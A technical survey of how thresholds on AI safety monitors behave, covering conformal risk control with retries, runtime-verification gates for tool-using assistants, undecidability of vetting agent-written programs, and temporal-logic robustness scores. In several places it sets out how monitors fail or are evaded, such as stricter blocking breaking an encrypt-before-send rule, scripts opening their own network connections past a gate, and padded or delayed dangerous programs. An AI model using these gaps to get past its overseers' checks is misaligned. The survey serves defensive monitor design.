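### Trying again until an answer passes

Users dislike getting no answer, so when the monitor withholds an answer, a system may keep drawing new ones until one passes. The threshold then affects which answers the system produces as well as which ones it removes. Suppose the ten answers in the opening example were equally likely drafts for a single query. The system would give a wrong answer 25% of the time at the looser threshold and 50% of the time at the stricter one. Since every query eventually gets an answer, the joint risk equals the conditional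 risk, so it can also rise when the threshold is made stricter.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyses this arrangement with three probabilities. A draft is correct with probability p, and the checker accepts a correct draft with probability t and a wrong one with probability f. The probability that a draft passes is then s = tp + f(1 − p). If the drafts are independent and the system may try up to N of them, the user gets a wrong answer with probability

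[f(1 − p)/s] × [1 − (1 − s)^N].

The first factor is the chance that an accepted draft is wrong, and the second is the chance that at least one draft passes. A stricter bar lowers both t and f. With one draft, the formula reduces to f(1 − p), which cannot rise as the bar gets stricter. With unlimited drafts, only the first factor remains, and it rises if t falls proportionally more than f.

Suppose 30% of a model's drafts are correct. At a loose threshold, the checker accepts 90% of the correct drafts and 20% of the wrong ones. At a stricter threshold, it accepts 30% of the correct drafts and 10% of the wrong ones.

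| Drafts allowed | Wrong answers, loose bar | Wrong answers, stricter bar |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 7% |
| 5 | 32% | 25% |
| 10 | 34% | 36% |
| No limit | 34% | 44% |

The stricter threshold is safer than the looser one with five drafts per query but more dangerous with ten. A developer who tests thresholds with one draft per query and then allows retries could therefore choose the worse of the two.

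Retries also make a system less likely to withhold answers to hard questions. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) models a system given a mixture of easy and hard tasks. Suppose the checker accepts 90% of correct drafts and 10% of wrong ones, and only 5% of the model's drafts on a hard task are correct. Without retries, the system withholds its answer on 86% of hard tasks. With unlimited retries, it answers all of them, and 68% of those answers are wrong. On an easy task, where 80% of drafts are correct, under 3% of the answers are wrong.

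### Calibrating without monotonicity

Conformal risk control set λ for the monitor that halts an answer partway. The method's proof assumes that the loss never rises as the threshold becomes stricter. The conditional risk violates this assumption, and so does any risk measured after retries.

*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) revisits a known example in which searching over thresholds can itself break the guarantee. Every threshold except the strictest has the same unacceptable error rate, and errors at different thresholds are independent. Suppose this rate is 40%, the target is 20% and the operator has 19 recorded examples. The standard rule accepts a threshold that shows at most three errors in the 19, and each bad threshold has a 2.3% chance of doing so by luck. If the operator searches 100 bad thresholds, the chance that at least one passes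 is about 90%, and the expected error rate is 36%. With ten bad thresholds, the expected error rate would be 8%. The example is extreme, because neighbouring thresholds normally have similar losses.

**Using the worst stricter loss.** The original work on conformal risk control proposed a fix called loss monotonization, which replaces each example's loss at a threshold with the highest loss at that threshold or any stricter one. The new loss cannot rise as the threshold gets stricter, so the usual guarantee applies in full. However, the method makes the monitor more cautious, sometimes extremely so. Suppose a monitor filters claims out of a long medical answer, and the loss is the share of retained claims that are false. If the claim with the highest confidence is false, a very strict threshold keeps only that claim, and the loss is 100%. Monotonization then assigns a loss of 100% to every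 looser threshold too, including one that keeps the false claim along with 19 true ones, where the real loss is 5%.

Applying the same operation to the average loss curve usually gives looser thresholds, but the guarantee then holds only in the limit of infinite data.

Aldirawi and colleagues keep the loss unchanged and limit the number of candidate thresholds. With m candidates and n independent examples, the expected loss exceeds the target by at most an amount of order √(log m / n). For 100 candidates and a loss between 0 and 1, the bound on this excess is 5.6 percentage points with 1,000 examples and 1.8 with 10,000. To guarantee an expected loss of at most 10% with 1,000 examples, an operator must therefore set the target at 4.4%, and the strictest threshold must meet that lower target. Aldirawi and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions, no analysis of the standard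 rule can give a bound of smaller order.

Aldirawi and colleagues compared the repairs on COCO, a collection of photographs with labelled objects, using a loss that penalised both missed objects and long lists of detections. The standard method kept 5.1 detections per image on average, and its measured loss exceeded the target in about 48% of random splits. Their corrected method kept 8.7 and exceeded the target in about 1% of splits, while loss monotonization kept 12.6 and exceeded it in about 2%. The standard method guarantees only an average loss, and its average was close to the target, so the 48% isn't evidence that it failed. The experiment does show how many extra detections the more cautious methods keep. Their exact guarantee requires the strictest setting to meet the lower target, which they acknowledge they could not establish.

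**Measuring stability.** *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) measures how much the choice of threshold depends on any single example. The paper again compares the real operator with a hypothetical one who also sees the new query's loss and can therefore keep the expected loss within the target. If leaving out one example raises the average loss by at most β, the real operator's expected loss exceeds the target by at most β. For a monotone loss, with the usual correction, β is zero.

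To apply this to selective classification with a target α, Angelopoulos gives a wrong answer a loss of 1, a correct answer 0 and a withheld answer α. The average is at most α exactly when the conditional risk is at most α. Raising the bar past a wrong answer lowers its loss from 1 to α, while raising it past a correct answer increases the loss from 0 to α, so this loss is not monotone. The excess β is at most

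2 × max(α, 1 − α) × E[K] / (n + 1),

where K is the largest number of places that the threshold moves in the confidence ranking when one example is removed. With a 10% target, 1,000 examples and an average K of 5, the bound is 0.9 percentage points. A score that ranks errors well keeps K small. A poor score can leave the error rate hovering near the target over a long stretch of the ranking, and removing one example may then move the threshold a long way.

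On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, Angelopoulos estimated β at 0.006 with 1,000 examples and a target accuracy of 90%. The uncorrected method's accuracy was just below 90%. The estimate came from the bootstrap, which resamples the recorded data, and Angelopoulos notes that nobody has yet proved the bootstrap valid here. The excess applies to the constructed loss, so one must divide it by the coverage to bound the conditional risk, a step that the paper's corollary omits. At 50% coverage, the excess doubles from 0.6 to 1.2 percentage points.

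**Searching from the safe end.** The standard rule picks the loosest threshold that passes, even if some stricter threshold fails. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from a setting known to be safe and loosens it step by step, stopping before the first setting that fails. A lucky pass at a looser setting then has no effect. The guarantee is α + Kε, where K here limits how fast the loss can change with the threshold, and ε measures how far the chosen threshold moves on average when one example is replaced. Both K and ε must be small for the guarantee to be useful, and K depends on data that the operator has not seen.

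The experiment used medical questions that GPT-3.5-Turbo had answered. GPT-4o split each answer into separate claims, and the monitor removed claims with low confidence. Across 25 random splits of the data, the average share of retained claims that were false stayed at or below the target at every level tested. The procedure also kept at least as many true claims as loss monotonization or *Learn then Test*, an older method based on hypothesis tests, and often many more. This is good experimental evidence, but the theorem does not directly cover a filter with a hard threshold, because the false share jumps whenever a claim drops out, so no finite K limits its rate of change.

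Prinster and colleagues solve this problem for systems in which the setting controls the distribution of answers, as it does with retries. They assume the operator has an older model with acceptable risk and a newer one whose risk is unknown. A cap limits how many times as often the system may give an answer as the older model would, before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. Suppose the newer model gives some answer 20% of the time, the older one gives it 1% of the time, and the cap is 5. When the system draws this answer from the newer model, it accepts it with probability 1/4 and otherwise draws again. Raising the cap shifts the distribution of answers from nearly the older model's to nearly the newer model's.

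To choose the cap, the method reweights the older model's recorded answers according to how likely the capped system would be to give each one. It then raises the cap from its lowest value while the estimated risk, with an allowance for the unseen query, stays within the target. The capped probabilities change gradually with the cap by construction, so the smoothness condition no longer depends on the unknown loss. The remaining excess risk depends on how much one example can move the chosen cap. The operator needs a safe older model and must be able to compute both models' probabilities. The theorem also assumes exact weights, which require too much computation, so the experiments used approximations.

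**Testing thresholds in a fixed order.** *Learn then Test* (2021) approves a threshold only if the recorded data reject the hypothesis that its risk is too high. In one version, the operator fixes the order of the tests in advance, usually from strict to loose, and stops at the first threshold that fails. The chance of approving any bad threshold is then at most δ, the error probability of a single test, because the procedure can't approve a bad threshold without first approving the earliest bad one in the order. This holds whatever the shape of the risk curve.

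This guarantee holds for most calibration sets, so it needs more data than one that holds only on average. With δ = 10% and a target error rate of 10%, the model must give 150 answers without an error to pass a test based on Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound for averages, but only 22 to pass an exact binomial test. A very strict threshold leaves few answers to test, so a scan that starts there may stop at the first step even though a looser threshold would have passed. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) addresses the harder case of two settings, one that shapes the answer and one that decides whether to give it.

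### The least a model must withhold

None of these repairs helps if the model is wrong too often. Suppose it gets 24 of 100 queries wrong and the operator wants at most 10% of given answers to be wrong. Even a perfect score, which withholds only wrong answers, must withhold 16 of them, because withholding 15 leaves 9 errors among 85 answers, or 10.6%. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, states the general limit. If the model's error rate μ exceeds the target α, any valid method must withhold at least a share

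(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of its answers. More calibration data cannot lower this floor, and neither can a better statistical bound. If the score carries no information about errors, the conditional risk equals μ at every bar, and the only valid choice is to withhold everything.

Kotte calls the algebra elementary and presents the formula as a check to run before any calibration. Five language models were wrong about 80% of the time on average on NQ Open, a set of factual questions. A model with that error rate would have to withhold at least 78% of its answers to meet a 10% target. Across 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and strict target, fixed-order testing with Hoeffding's inequality certified 51. A bound that also used the variance of the errors certified 72, and one based on sequential betting certified 80.

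The floor applies to a fixed set of answers. A more accurate model lowers μ, and a second draft may be right where the first was wrong. In either case, the operator then has to calibrate for the new distribution.

### Threats missing from the calibration data

All these guarantees also assume that future queries resemble the recorded ones, apart from changes the system itself causes. In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) examined what happens to a threshold when a new kind of input arrives. They tested 24 monitors of image classifiers on nine threats each, including unfamiliar objects, blurred pictures and deliberate attacks. For each threat, they tuned the threshold on four datasets: ordinary images alone, ordinary images with that threat, ordinary images with the other eight threats, and ordinary images with all nine. They judged each threshold in two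 ways, which gave 1,728 results.

Thresholds worked best when they were tuned on ordinary images and the threat the monitor would later face. Adding other threats to the tuning data made them worse. When the threat was not known in advance, the most reliable method was to tune on ordinary images alone, balancing the share of errors caught against the share of correct predictions accepted. Tuning for the F1 score, a popular alternative, produced thresholds that rejected every test image in 116 of 864 early experiments. Dang and colleagues conclude that earlier evaluations, which often used similar data for tuning and testing, may have made monitors look more dependable than they are.

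Later conformal work added guarantees but did not remove this weakness. Kotte moved thresholds from one dataset to another in 16 cases where the model's error rate on the new data exceeded the target. A fixed threshold missed the target in 14 of them, and so did a rule that adjusted the threshold after each query. The adaptive rule's failure is weak evidence against adaptive thresholds in general, because the rule as printed lowers the threshold after a wrong answer, which lets more answers through. The rule also counts a withheld answer as having no risk, so at best it would control the joint risk. A monitor that was given the correct answer to every query, including those it withheld, certified none of the 16 cases, but it let through 65% to 97% of answers on data where the target was achievable.

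When the operator knows how the new data differ, Aldirawi and colleagues correct for the difference by weighting each recorded example by how much more common that kind of example has become. If some kind is ten times as common as before, their bound on the excess risk becomes at least ten times as large, and reducing it to its former size takes about a hundred times as many examples. The operator has no weights for a threat that nobody has foreseen.

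## Rules about sequences of actions

A monitor can judge a chatbot's answer by scoring it. But an assistant that uses tools takes a sequence of actions, and some rules concern their order. Suppose a company lets an AI assistant handle its files and email under the rule "never send a file that has not been encrypted". The assistant may send a contract only after encrypting it, but the send action looks the same whether or not it did.

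### From a rule to an automaton

Runtime verification is the field of checking running systems against written specifications. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* describes monitors that a tool builds from a specification. They run alongside a system and report whether it has satisfied or violated that specification. Such a monitor is often an automaton, a machine that moves between states as it reads actions.

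For one file, the automaton starts in the state "plain". An encrypt action moves it to "encrypted", where sending is allowed. A send action in the state "plain" moves it to "violated", which it never leaves. Every other action leaves the state unchanged. A fuller version would return to "plain" when someone decrypts the file. To cover many files, the monitor keeps one state for each.

The sequence "read the contract, send the contract" is a bad prefix, meaning a finite beginning of a trace that breaks the rule no matter what follows. Encrypting the contract afterwards doesn't help, because the unencrypted version has already gone out. The automaton is in the state "violated" exactly when the trace so far contains a bad prefix, so the monitor only has to store the current states, not the whole history.

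Schneider calls machines of this kind security automata. His first example bars a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The automaton has two states, "no file read" and "file read". The second has no transition for a send, so the automaton rejects any run that attempts a send in that state. Security automata may have infinitely many states, and the encryption rule needs infinitely many if the assistant can create any number of files.

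### What survives extra halts

In open loop, the trace under a stricter halting monitor is a prefix of the trace under a looser one. A trace violates a safety property only if it has a finite prefix that no continuation can repair. If the stricter monitor's trace had such a prefix, the looser monitor's trace would have it too. Every safety property that holds at the looser threshold therefore holds at the stricter one.

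The argument assumes only that if a trace satisfies the property, so does every beginning of that trace. Some requirements that are not safety properties meet this condition, such as "The assistant sends only finitely many files." No finite beginning can violate that requirement, so no monitor can detect a violation, but cutting a trace short cannot violate it. If a property does not meet the condition, some trace satisfies it but has a beginning that does not, and a stricter monitor could halt there.

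Rules that require something to happen eventually often fail the test. Suppose the assistant makes a temporary unencrypted copy of each file, encrypts the copy, sends the encrypted version and then deletes the unencrypted one. The company also requires the assistant to eventually delete every unencrypted copy. If the delete action scores 0.6 and the others score at least 0.8, a halting monitor with a threshold of 0.5 allows the whole sequence. With a threshold of 0.7, it halts the run just before the deletion, and the unencrypted copy stays on the disk.

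Adding a deadline can turn such a rule into a safety property, but a halted system can still break it. Schneider observes that "no user waits forever for a resource" is not a safety property, but "no user waits longer than a fixed maximum" is, because a violation shows as soon as the time runs out. By the same reasoning, "delete every plain copy within an hour" is a safety property, so the proof appears to cover it. But the formal trace ends at the halt, before the deadline, while in the office the hour passes and the copy is still there. Basin and colleagues (2012) refine Schneider's theory by separating actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the passing of time. The survival result holds in practice only if the monitor can prevent every action that could complete a violation.

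The fallback can also break the rule. For example, a monitor that halts the assistant and then emails the unfinished work to a human reviewer may send an unencrypted file.

The result does not cover confidentiality. Schneider points out that whether a program leaks a secret depends on what it would have done if the secret had been different, so a single trace cannot satisfy or violate the requirement. Suppose the assistant sends an outside partner the same short note whether or not a file mentions fraud. The monitor scores the note 0.8 if the file is clean and 0.65 if it mentions fraud. At a threshold of 0.5, the partner always gets the note and cannot tell whether the file mentions fraud. At 0.7, the monitor halts the run only when the file mentions fraud, so the partner can infer from a missing note that it does.

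### Blocking one action and letting the next through

Many tool monitors block single actions instead of halting the run. Suppose an assistant proposes to encrypt a contract and then send it, and the monitor gives "encrypt" a safety score of 0.6 and "send" a score of 0.8. These scores are plausible, since ransomware also encrypts files, while assistants often send email.

| Threshold | Trace if the monitor halts | Trace if the monitor blocks |
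|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | encrypt, send | encrypt, send |
| 0.7 | nothing | send |
| 0.9 | nothing | nothing |

With blocking, the assistant obeys the rule at a threshold of 0.5, breaks it at 0.7 and obeys it again at 0.9. Nested halts still holds for each proposal, but the extra block at 0.7 removes the action that made the next action safe.

For a fixed sequence of proposals and scores, the stricter monitor's trace consists of the actions in the looser monitor's trace that also pass the stricter threshold. A stricter blocking monitor can therefore delete actions anywhere in the trace, while a stricter halting monitor can only remove actions from the end. A rule still holds after any such deletion if it is closed under deletion, meaning that removing any actions from a trace that obeys the rule leaves a trace that also obeys it.

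A stricter monitor can break a rule that lacks this closure. Some trace obeys the rule but would violate it if certain actions were removed. If the assistant proposes that whole trace and the monitor scores those actions 0.6 and all the others 0.8, the rule holds at a threshold of 0.5 and fails at 0.7. This assumes that the monitor can score the same action differently at different moments, as it can when the score depends on context. For a safety property, it is enough to check that removing any single action from a trace that obeys the rule leaves a trace that also obeys it. Any violation would show in a finite beginning of the trace, from which the monitor has deleted only finitely many actions.

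Schneider's rule against sending after reading is closed under deletion, because removing a read or a send cannot create a send that follows a read. The encryption rule is not, because blocking the encryption can leave a later action that required it. In general, extra blocking can break a rule that requires an earlier action before a later one, but not a rule that only prohibits an action after an earlier one.

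A spending limit still holds under a stricter monitor if every transaction adds to the total, but it may fail if some transactions are refunds. Suppose the limit is 100 and the assistant pays 80, collects a refund of 50 and pays another 60. The total never exceeds 90. If a stricter monitor blocks only the refund, the total reaches 140.

These results hold in open loop. In closed loop, the assistant may notice that the encryption failed and keep the file back.

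### Replacing an action

A monitor that replaces actions can remove one that a later action depends on, and can add one that nobody proposed. Suppose the monitor at 0.7 replaces "encrypt" with "compress". Compressing a file breaks no rule, but the assistant then sends the file unencrypted. Ray considers replacements that are allowed given what has already happened. Such a replacement does not itself violate the rule, but the monitor must still check every later action against the changed trace.

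Some replacements cannot break a particular rule. If a monitor reduces a payment from 80 to 50, the assistant stays within any spending limit that it would have met with the original payment.

### A gate that remembers

A rule may depend on the order of actions, such as a rule that the assistant must encrypt a file before sending it. If a gate scores each action separately, no threshold lets it enforce this rule and still allow encrypted files to be sent. To allow them, the gate must pass both "encrypt" and "send", so it also passes "send" when no encryption came first.

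The company can combine the score with the automaton, so that an action goes ahead only if its score is high enough and it would not move the automaton to "violated". At a threshold of 0.7, the gate still blocks the encryption because of its score. The automaton stays in the state "plain", so the gate also blocks the send when the assistant proposes it. The rule now holds at every threshold, so a stricter setting cannot cause a violation. It does make the assistant less useful, since at 0.7 the assistant can no longer encrypt anything.

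This works only if the automaton tracks the actions that took effect, not the ones the assistant proposed. Suppose the automaton comes before the score filter. When the assistant proposes encrypting the contract, the automaton moves to "encrypted". The filter then blocks the encryption, but the automaton still allows the assistant to send the unencrypted contract. The same fault occurs when encryption fails because the disk is full, if the automaton records calls to the encryption tool without checking whether they succeeded. In Ray's model, the gate decides from the history of actions that took effect, and a blocked action leaves the automaton's state unchanged.

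This also limits how engineers can combine monitors. Schneider shows that several monitors that halt the system can run together and enforce all of their rules at once. But if one monitor blocks actions and lets the run continue, the others need access to what it blocked.

### Which rules a monitor can enforce

Schneider derived his theory by asking what a monitor can do if it observes only the steps taken so far and can only terminate the program. Such a monitor cannot allow a violation that a later step might repair, because the program might stop first. It must reject every forbidden run after finitely many steps, because it never observes an infinite run as a whole. It also checks each run separately, and only safety properties meet all three conditions.

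The converse is false, because some safety properties have no such monitor. For instance, a rule may be so complicated that no algorithm can recognise its bad prefixes. Schneider remarks in a footnote that replacing a forbidden step with an acceptable one is "not materially different" from terminating the program. He is discussing a monitor that checks steps against the rule and acts only on those that would violate it. The monitor in the encryption example blocks steps for another reason, and there, whether the assistant breaks the rule depends on whether the monitor replaces the step or terminates the program.

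Ligatti and colleagues showed that monitors can enforce more than safety properties if they can suppress actions and insert them again later. For example, an edit automaton can enforce the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. It holds back each payment until the program issues the confirmation, then releases both. If the program never issues the confirmation, the automaton never releases the payment, so the output always obeys the rule.

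This method works for renewal properties, in which an infinite trace is acceptable exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings are. With payments and confirmations, the monitor can bring its output up to date each time everything so far has been confirmed. The program must be able to continue in the meantime without the payment's result, because an assistant that waits for the bank's reply before doing anything else would be stuck.

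Being able to enforce a rule is also different from being able to tell whether a system obeys it. Falcone, Fernandez and Mounier (2012), in *What can you Verify and Enforce at Runtime?*, treat both questions within a single classification of properties. An observer can never give a final verdict on the payment rule, because after any finite trace a new payment may go unconfirmed or a late confirmation may still arrive. A monitor that holds payments back can still enforce the rule. A monitor that can only halt the system cannot enforce "the assistant eventually sends a report", because it cannot make the assistant send one, but it can confirm that the report has gone out.

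### Actions that nobody can take back

Ray's preprint of July 2026 examines gates for tool calls that have irreversible effects. When the assistant proposes an action, the gate must immediately allow it, block it or substitute another. It cannot hold a payment in a buffer for later release, so it lacks the extra power that buffering gives edit automata.

The gate must be sound whatever the assistant proposes, and transparent at every step, so it never alters an action in a sequence that obeys the rule throughout. The theorem grants the gate an oracle, a fixed set of yes-or-no facts that are always correct, such as whether an email contains personal data. Under these conditions, a deterministic gate can enforce a rule exactly when three things hold:

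- at least one trace obeys the rule;
- the rule is a safety property;
- the gate's own automaton can recognise the good prefixes, the finite beginnings that contain no violation.

One direction of the proof constructs the gate described above. The gate runs the automaton on the actions that took effect and blocks any proposed action that would lead to a violation. It never blocks an action in a sequence that obeys the rule.

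For the other direction, suppose a gate enforces a rule that is not a safety property. Then some infinite trace violates the rule even though each of its finite beginnings could continue into an acceptable trace. With the payment rule, this could be one payment followed by endless balance checks. The gate receives these actions one at a time. Transparency forces it to allow the payment, which could be the start of a compliant trace. It must also allow each balance check, because a confirmation could still follow. The gate's decisions depend only on the past, the current proposal and the oracle's answers, so it cannot distinguish the violating trace from the acceptable ones. It therefore allows the whole violating trace, which contradicts soundness.

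The same argument applies to a randomized gate. To be transparent, it must allow each step with probability 1, so it allows the whole violating trace with probability 1. Allowing substitutions doesn't enlarge the class of enforceable rules either, because a transparent gate must not substitute anything while the trace could still end up satisfying the rule.

The encryption rule satisfies the theorem's conditions, given either an oracle that recognises encrypted files or a reliable record of completed encryptions. The theorem does not apply if the facts come from a fallible classifier, a case that Ray treats separately with statistical methods.

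### Checking the rules themselves

A company may write hundreds of rules and want to know whether each one can stop anything. A rule that no sequence of actions can violate is probably a mistake. Ray asks whether software can detect such rules, and the answer depends on the language the company writes them in.

If rules may use two counters that can go up, go down and be tested for zero, no algorithm can determine for every rule whether it ever stops anything. Two such counters are enough to simulate any computer program, by a classical result about machines that Marvin Minsky studied. Ray constructs a rule whose automaton runs one step of a simulated program each time the assistant performs an action called "tick", and reports a violation if the program finishes. An algorithm that could determine whether this rule ever stops anything could also determine whether an arbitrary program ever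 finishes, which is the halting problem that Alan Turing proved no algorithm can solve. A gate can still enforce the rule, since it only has to update the two counters and check the current state.

Ray also defines a restricted language in which an algorithm can always answer the question. Counters in this language can only grow, and a rule may compare them with fixed numbers but not with each other. The difference between two growing counters can shrink, so comparing them would in effect allow a counter that decreases. Each recipient or file has its own counters, and rules may not combine those of different recipients. The language can still express spending limits per recipient, quotas, "no sending after the user revokes access" and "log in before opening a record".

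The analysis is possible because it can treat all totals above the limit as one value and needs to follow only one recipient, however many the company has. If the limit is 100, all totals above 100 have the same consequences. Recipients do not affect one another, so if the assistant can exceed the limit for any recipient, it can do so in a run that involves only that recipient. The analysis runs in polynomial space, meaning that the memory it needs grows moderately with the length of the rules, although the time may grow exponentially.

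Software can analyse rules written in the restricted language, but some of these rules may still fail when a score filter blocks more actions. For example, "log in before opening a record" fails if the filter blocks the login but lets the record be opened. Spending limits are closed under deletion, meaning that removing actions from a sequence that obeys the limit never breaks it, because each action can only increase the total.

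### When the action is a program

Some assistants can write a program and run it. A gate that has to approve the program before it runs must predict what the program will do, and two 2026 preprints prove that no gate can do this correctly for every program.

Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, take one program known to be dangerous and count every program that computes the same function as dangerous too. A guardrail is sound if it blocks all of these programs and complete if it blocks nothing else. An algorithm that was both sound and complete could decide whether any given program computes that function. Rice's theorem, a standard result of computability theory, shows that no algorithm can do this.

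A finite list of forbidden programs is not sound, because an attacker can make endless new versions of a dangerous program by adding useless instructions. A list of permitted tools helps little if it includes an interpreter, such as Python's, because the assistant can request only that interpreter and pass it the dangerous program as data.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, examines what evidence a gatekeeper could have for its verdicts. Suppose the rule forbids one operation. If a program performs it after 5,000 steps, anyone can confirm the violation by running the program that long. No comparable kind of evidence covers every program that never performs it. Pérez-Acle's example is a program that searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. The program is safe if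 and only if Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem in number theory, is true.

The general proof, which follows earlier work by Alfonseca and colleagues, constructs a program that simulates an arbitrary computation and performs the forbidden operation if the computation finishes. Proving the program safe would prove that the computation never finishes, and no procedure can prove this in every case where it is true. For the rule "every request eventually gets an answer", no gatekeeper can confirm every case of compliance or every case of violation.

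A threshold on a computed score is also an algorithm, so at any setting it must let some dangerous programs through or stop some harmless ones.

These theorems rest on strong assumptions. The programming language must be able to express any computation, with no limit on running time or memory. The rule must be about what programs do, not how they are written. The gatekeeper must give correct verdicts on all programs, including ones written to defeat it, and it must do so without changing how they run.

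A time limit makes it possible to check programs without error, but the check can still be slow. If every program stops after T steps, a gatekeeper can run it in isolation for T steps and observe what it does. Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that is always right must take roughly T steps on some programs. The proof uses a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicted, so any checker that finishes early is wrong about that program.

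Franco and Gershenson similarly show that an algorithm can decide whether an agent is safe if the agent's memory, the size of the values it handles and the running time of its tools are all limited. Removing any one of these limits makes the problem undecidable again. Even with the limits, a tester that can only observe the agent's responses may have to try every possible state of its memory. If the memory holds ten entries with 100 possible values each, that is more than 10²⁰ states. The problem is still PSPACE-complete for a tester that can read the agent's code, so no efficient general method exists unless a widely held conjecture is false. The decidability result also assumes that an algorithm can recognise a dangerous program when the agent submits it for execution, which is impossible under Franco and Gershenson's own behavioural definition of danger.

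Ordinary programs may seldom delay a violation for long. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, about 1.6% of which were unsafe. Running each program for eight steps missed 30% of the unsafe 24-instruction programs, while running each for 128 steps missed no unsafe programs of any length. But random instructions are a poor model of the code an assistant writes, and an attacker can easily delay a violation beyond any fixed number of steps.

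A gatekeeper can also work without judging every program correctly. Pérez-Acle shows that a checkable list is enough if it includes every program the gatekeeper must admit and no forbidden one. The verifier for eBPF, a system for running small programs inside the Linux kernel, works on this principle. It admits only programs it can prove safe and rejects some harmless ones.

Alternatively, the company can let the program run and check each action when it happens. To enforce the encryption rule, a gate can wait until a script tries to send a file, look up whether the file is encrypted, and block the send if it isn't. Nobody has to work out beforehand whether the script will ever try to send an unencrypted file. This only works if every send passes through the gate. If the gate only approves the command that starts the script, the script can open its own network connection and send the file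 unchecked.

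## Speed and distance limits on a learned controller

If a car must stay more than 5 metres from every obstacle, a monitor can measure how close it is to breaking that rule, whereas a rule that an assistant must encrypt a file before sending it is either kept or broken. Suppose a neural network controls the car's speed as it approaches a parked truck, and the distance to the truck is 12 metres, then 9, then 6 at three successive steps. The car obeys the rule throughout, but its margin, the distance beyond the required 5 metres, shrinks from 7 metres to 4 and then to 1. A monitor that halts the network when the margin falls below 2 metres acts at step 3, and one that halts it below 5 metres acts at step 2.

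### The margin of a rule

Engineers can write such rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements on measurements that change over time. In an example from Maler and Ničković, a signal must always stay between −6 and 6. It must also settle between −1 and 1 within 600 time units of a trigger and stay there for at least 300.

The logic gives each rule a robustness value, the margin by which a trace obeys the rule (positive) or breaks it (negative). *Mining Requirements from Closed-Loop Control Models* (Jin, Donzé and colleagues, 2013) sets out how to compute it. The value of "distance above 5" is the distance minus 5. The value of "always A" is the lowest value of A over the period, and the value of "eventually A" is the highest. The value of "A and B" is the smaller of the two values, and "not A" reverses the sign of A's value.

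Robustness is therefore a safety score, and a threshold on it works like the thresholds in earlier sections. Requiring a margin of 2 metres on a minimum distance of 5 metres is the same as enforcing a minimum distance of 7 metres.

When a rule combines different quantities, the threshold also depends on the units. Jin and colleagues use the rule that a car never exceeds 120 mph and its engine never exceeds 4,500 rpm. If a drive peaks at 110 mph and 4,480 rpm, the margins are 10 and 20, and the robustness is the smaller of the two, 10. If the engineer measures engine speed in thousands of rpm, the second margin becomes 0.02, which is then the robustness. The drive therefore passes a threshold of 5 when engine speed is in rpm but fails it when engine speed is in thousands of rpm. Only the sign of the robustness is independent of the units, so an engineer who wants a threshold above zero must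 first put the margins on a common scale.

### Which direction is stricter

*Parametric Identification of Temporal Properties* (Asarin, Donzé and colleagues, 2012) studies formulas in which variables replace the fixed limits. It calls a variable's polarity positive if raising the variable makes the formula easier to satisfy, and negative if raising it makes the formula harder to satisfy. For example, c has negative polarity in "always farther than c metres", and τ has positive polarity in "stopped within τ seconds".

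An engineer can often read the polarity from the formula:

- A limit that a measurement must stay below is positive, and one that it must stay above is negative.
- If something must happen within a time window, the end of the window is positive and the start is negative.
- "Not" reverses the polarity, and so does the "if" part of an if-then rule.
- If a variable appears several times, all its appearances must point the same way.

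In the rule "whenever the distance is below p, the car brakes within s seconds", the parameter p is negative. Raising p makes the "if" part true at more distances, so the car has to brake in more situations and the rule is harder to satisfy. The deadline s is positive because raising it gives the car more time to brake, which makes the rule easier to satisfy.

If a variable has a polarity, moving it in the harder direction gives nested halts, because every trace that breaks the easier rule also breaks the harder one. Some variables have no polarity, such as p in the formula "x above p and y below p". With x = 5 and y = 1, the formula holds only for p between 1 and 5, so raising p from 0 to 3 makes it hold, and raising p further to 6 makes it fail again.

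Asarin and colleagues mention a similar case, in which a measurement must stay within a band that has a fixed width but can move up or down. Suppose a truck in a convoy must stay between p and p + 10 metres behind the truck ahead. Raising p from 5 to 10 forbids a gap of 7 metres but permits a gap of 18, which the old rule forbade. If the two ends of the band were separate variables, each would have a polarity.

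The same problem occurs in a safety score for drones that Zongo and Wei (2026), in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, use. Two drones should stay at least 100 metres apart. The score is

(distance² − 100²) + α × distance × separation speed,

where the separation speed is negative if the drones are approaching each other. A score below zero counts as unsafe. If two drones are 110 metres apart and closing at 10 metres per second, the score is 1,000 at α = 1 and −1,200 at α = 3, so the larger α is stricter. But if they are 90 metres apart and separating at the same speed, the score rises from −1,000 to 800, and the larger α accepts a pair that is already too close.

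### Checking the direction by machine

The polarity rules are reliable but incomplete. Jin and colleagues give a formula that has a direction the rules do not establish. It requires that if the signal is at least 3 at any moment in the one-second window starting at τ, it later drops below 3. τ sets both ends of the window, and the two ends have opposite polarities. Yet lowering τ can never turn the formula from true to false, because a signal that drops below 3 after a later moment also does so after any earlier one.

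Jin and colleagues find such cases with an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. The first query checks whether any signal satisfies the rule at one value of τ and breaks it at a higher value. If no such signal exists, raising τ never breaks the rule. A second query does the same for lowering τ. The solver took under 0.15 seconds on each of four sample formulas and found that, for one of them, both raising and lowering τ can break the rule.

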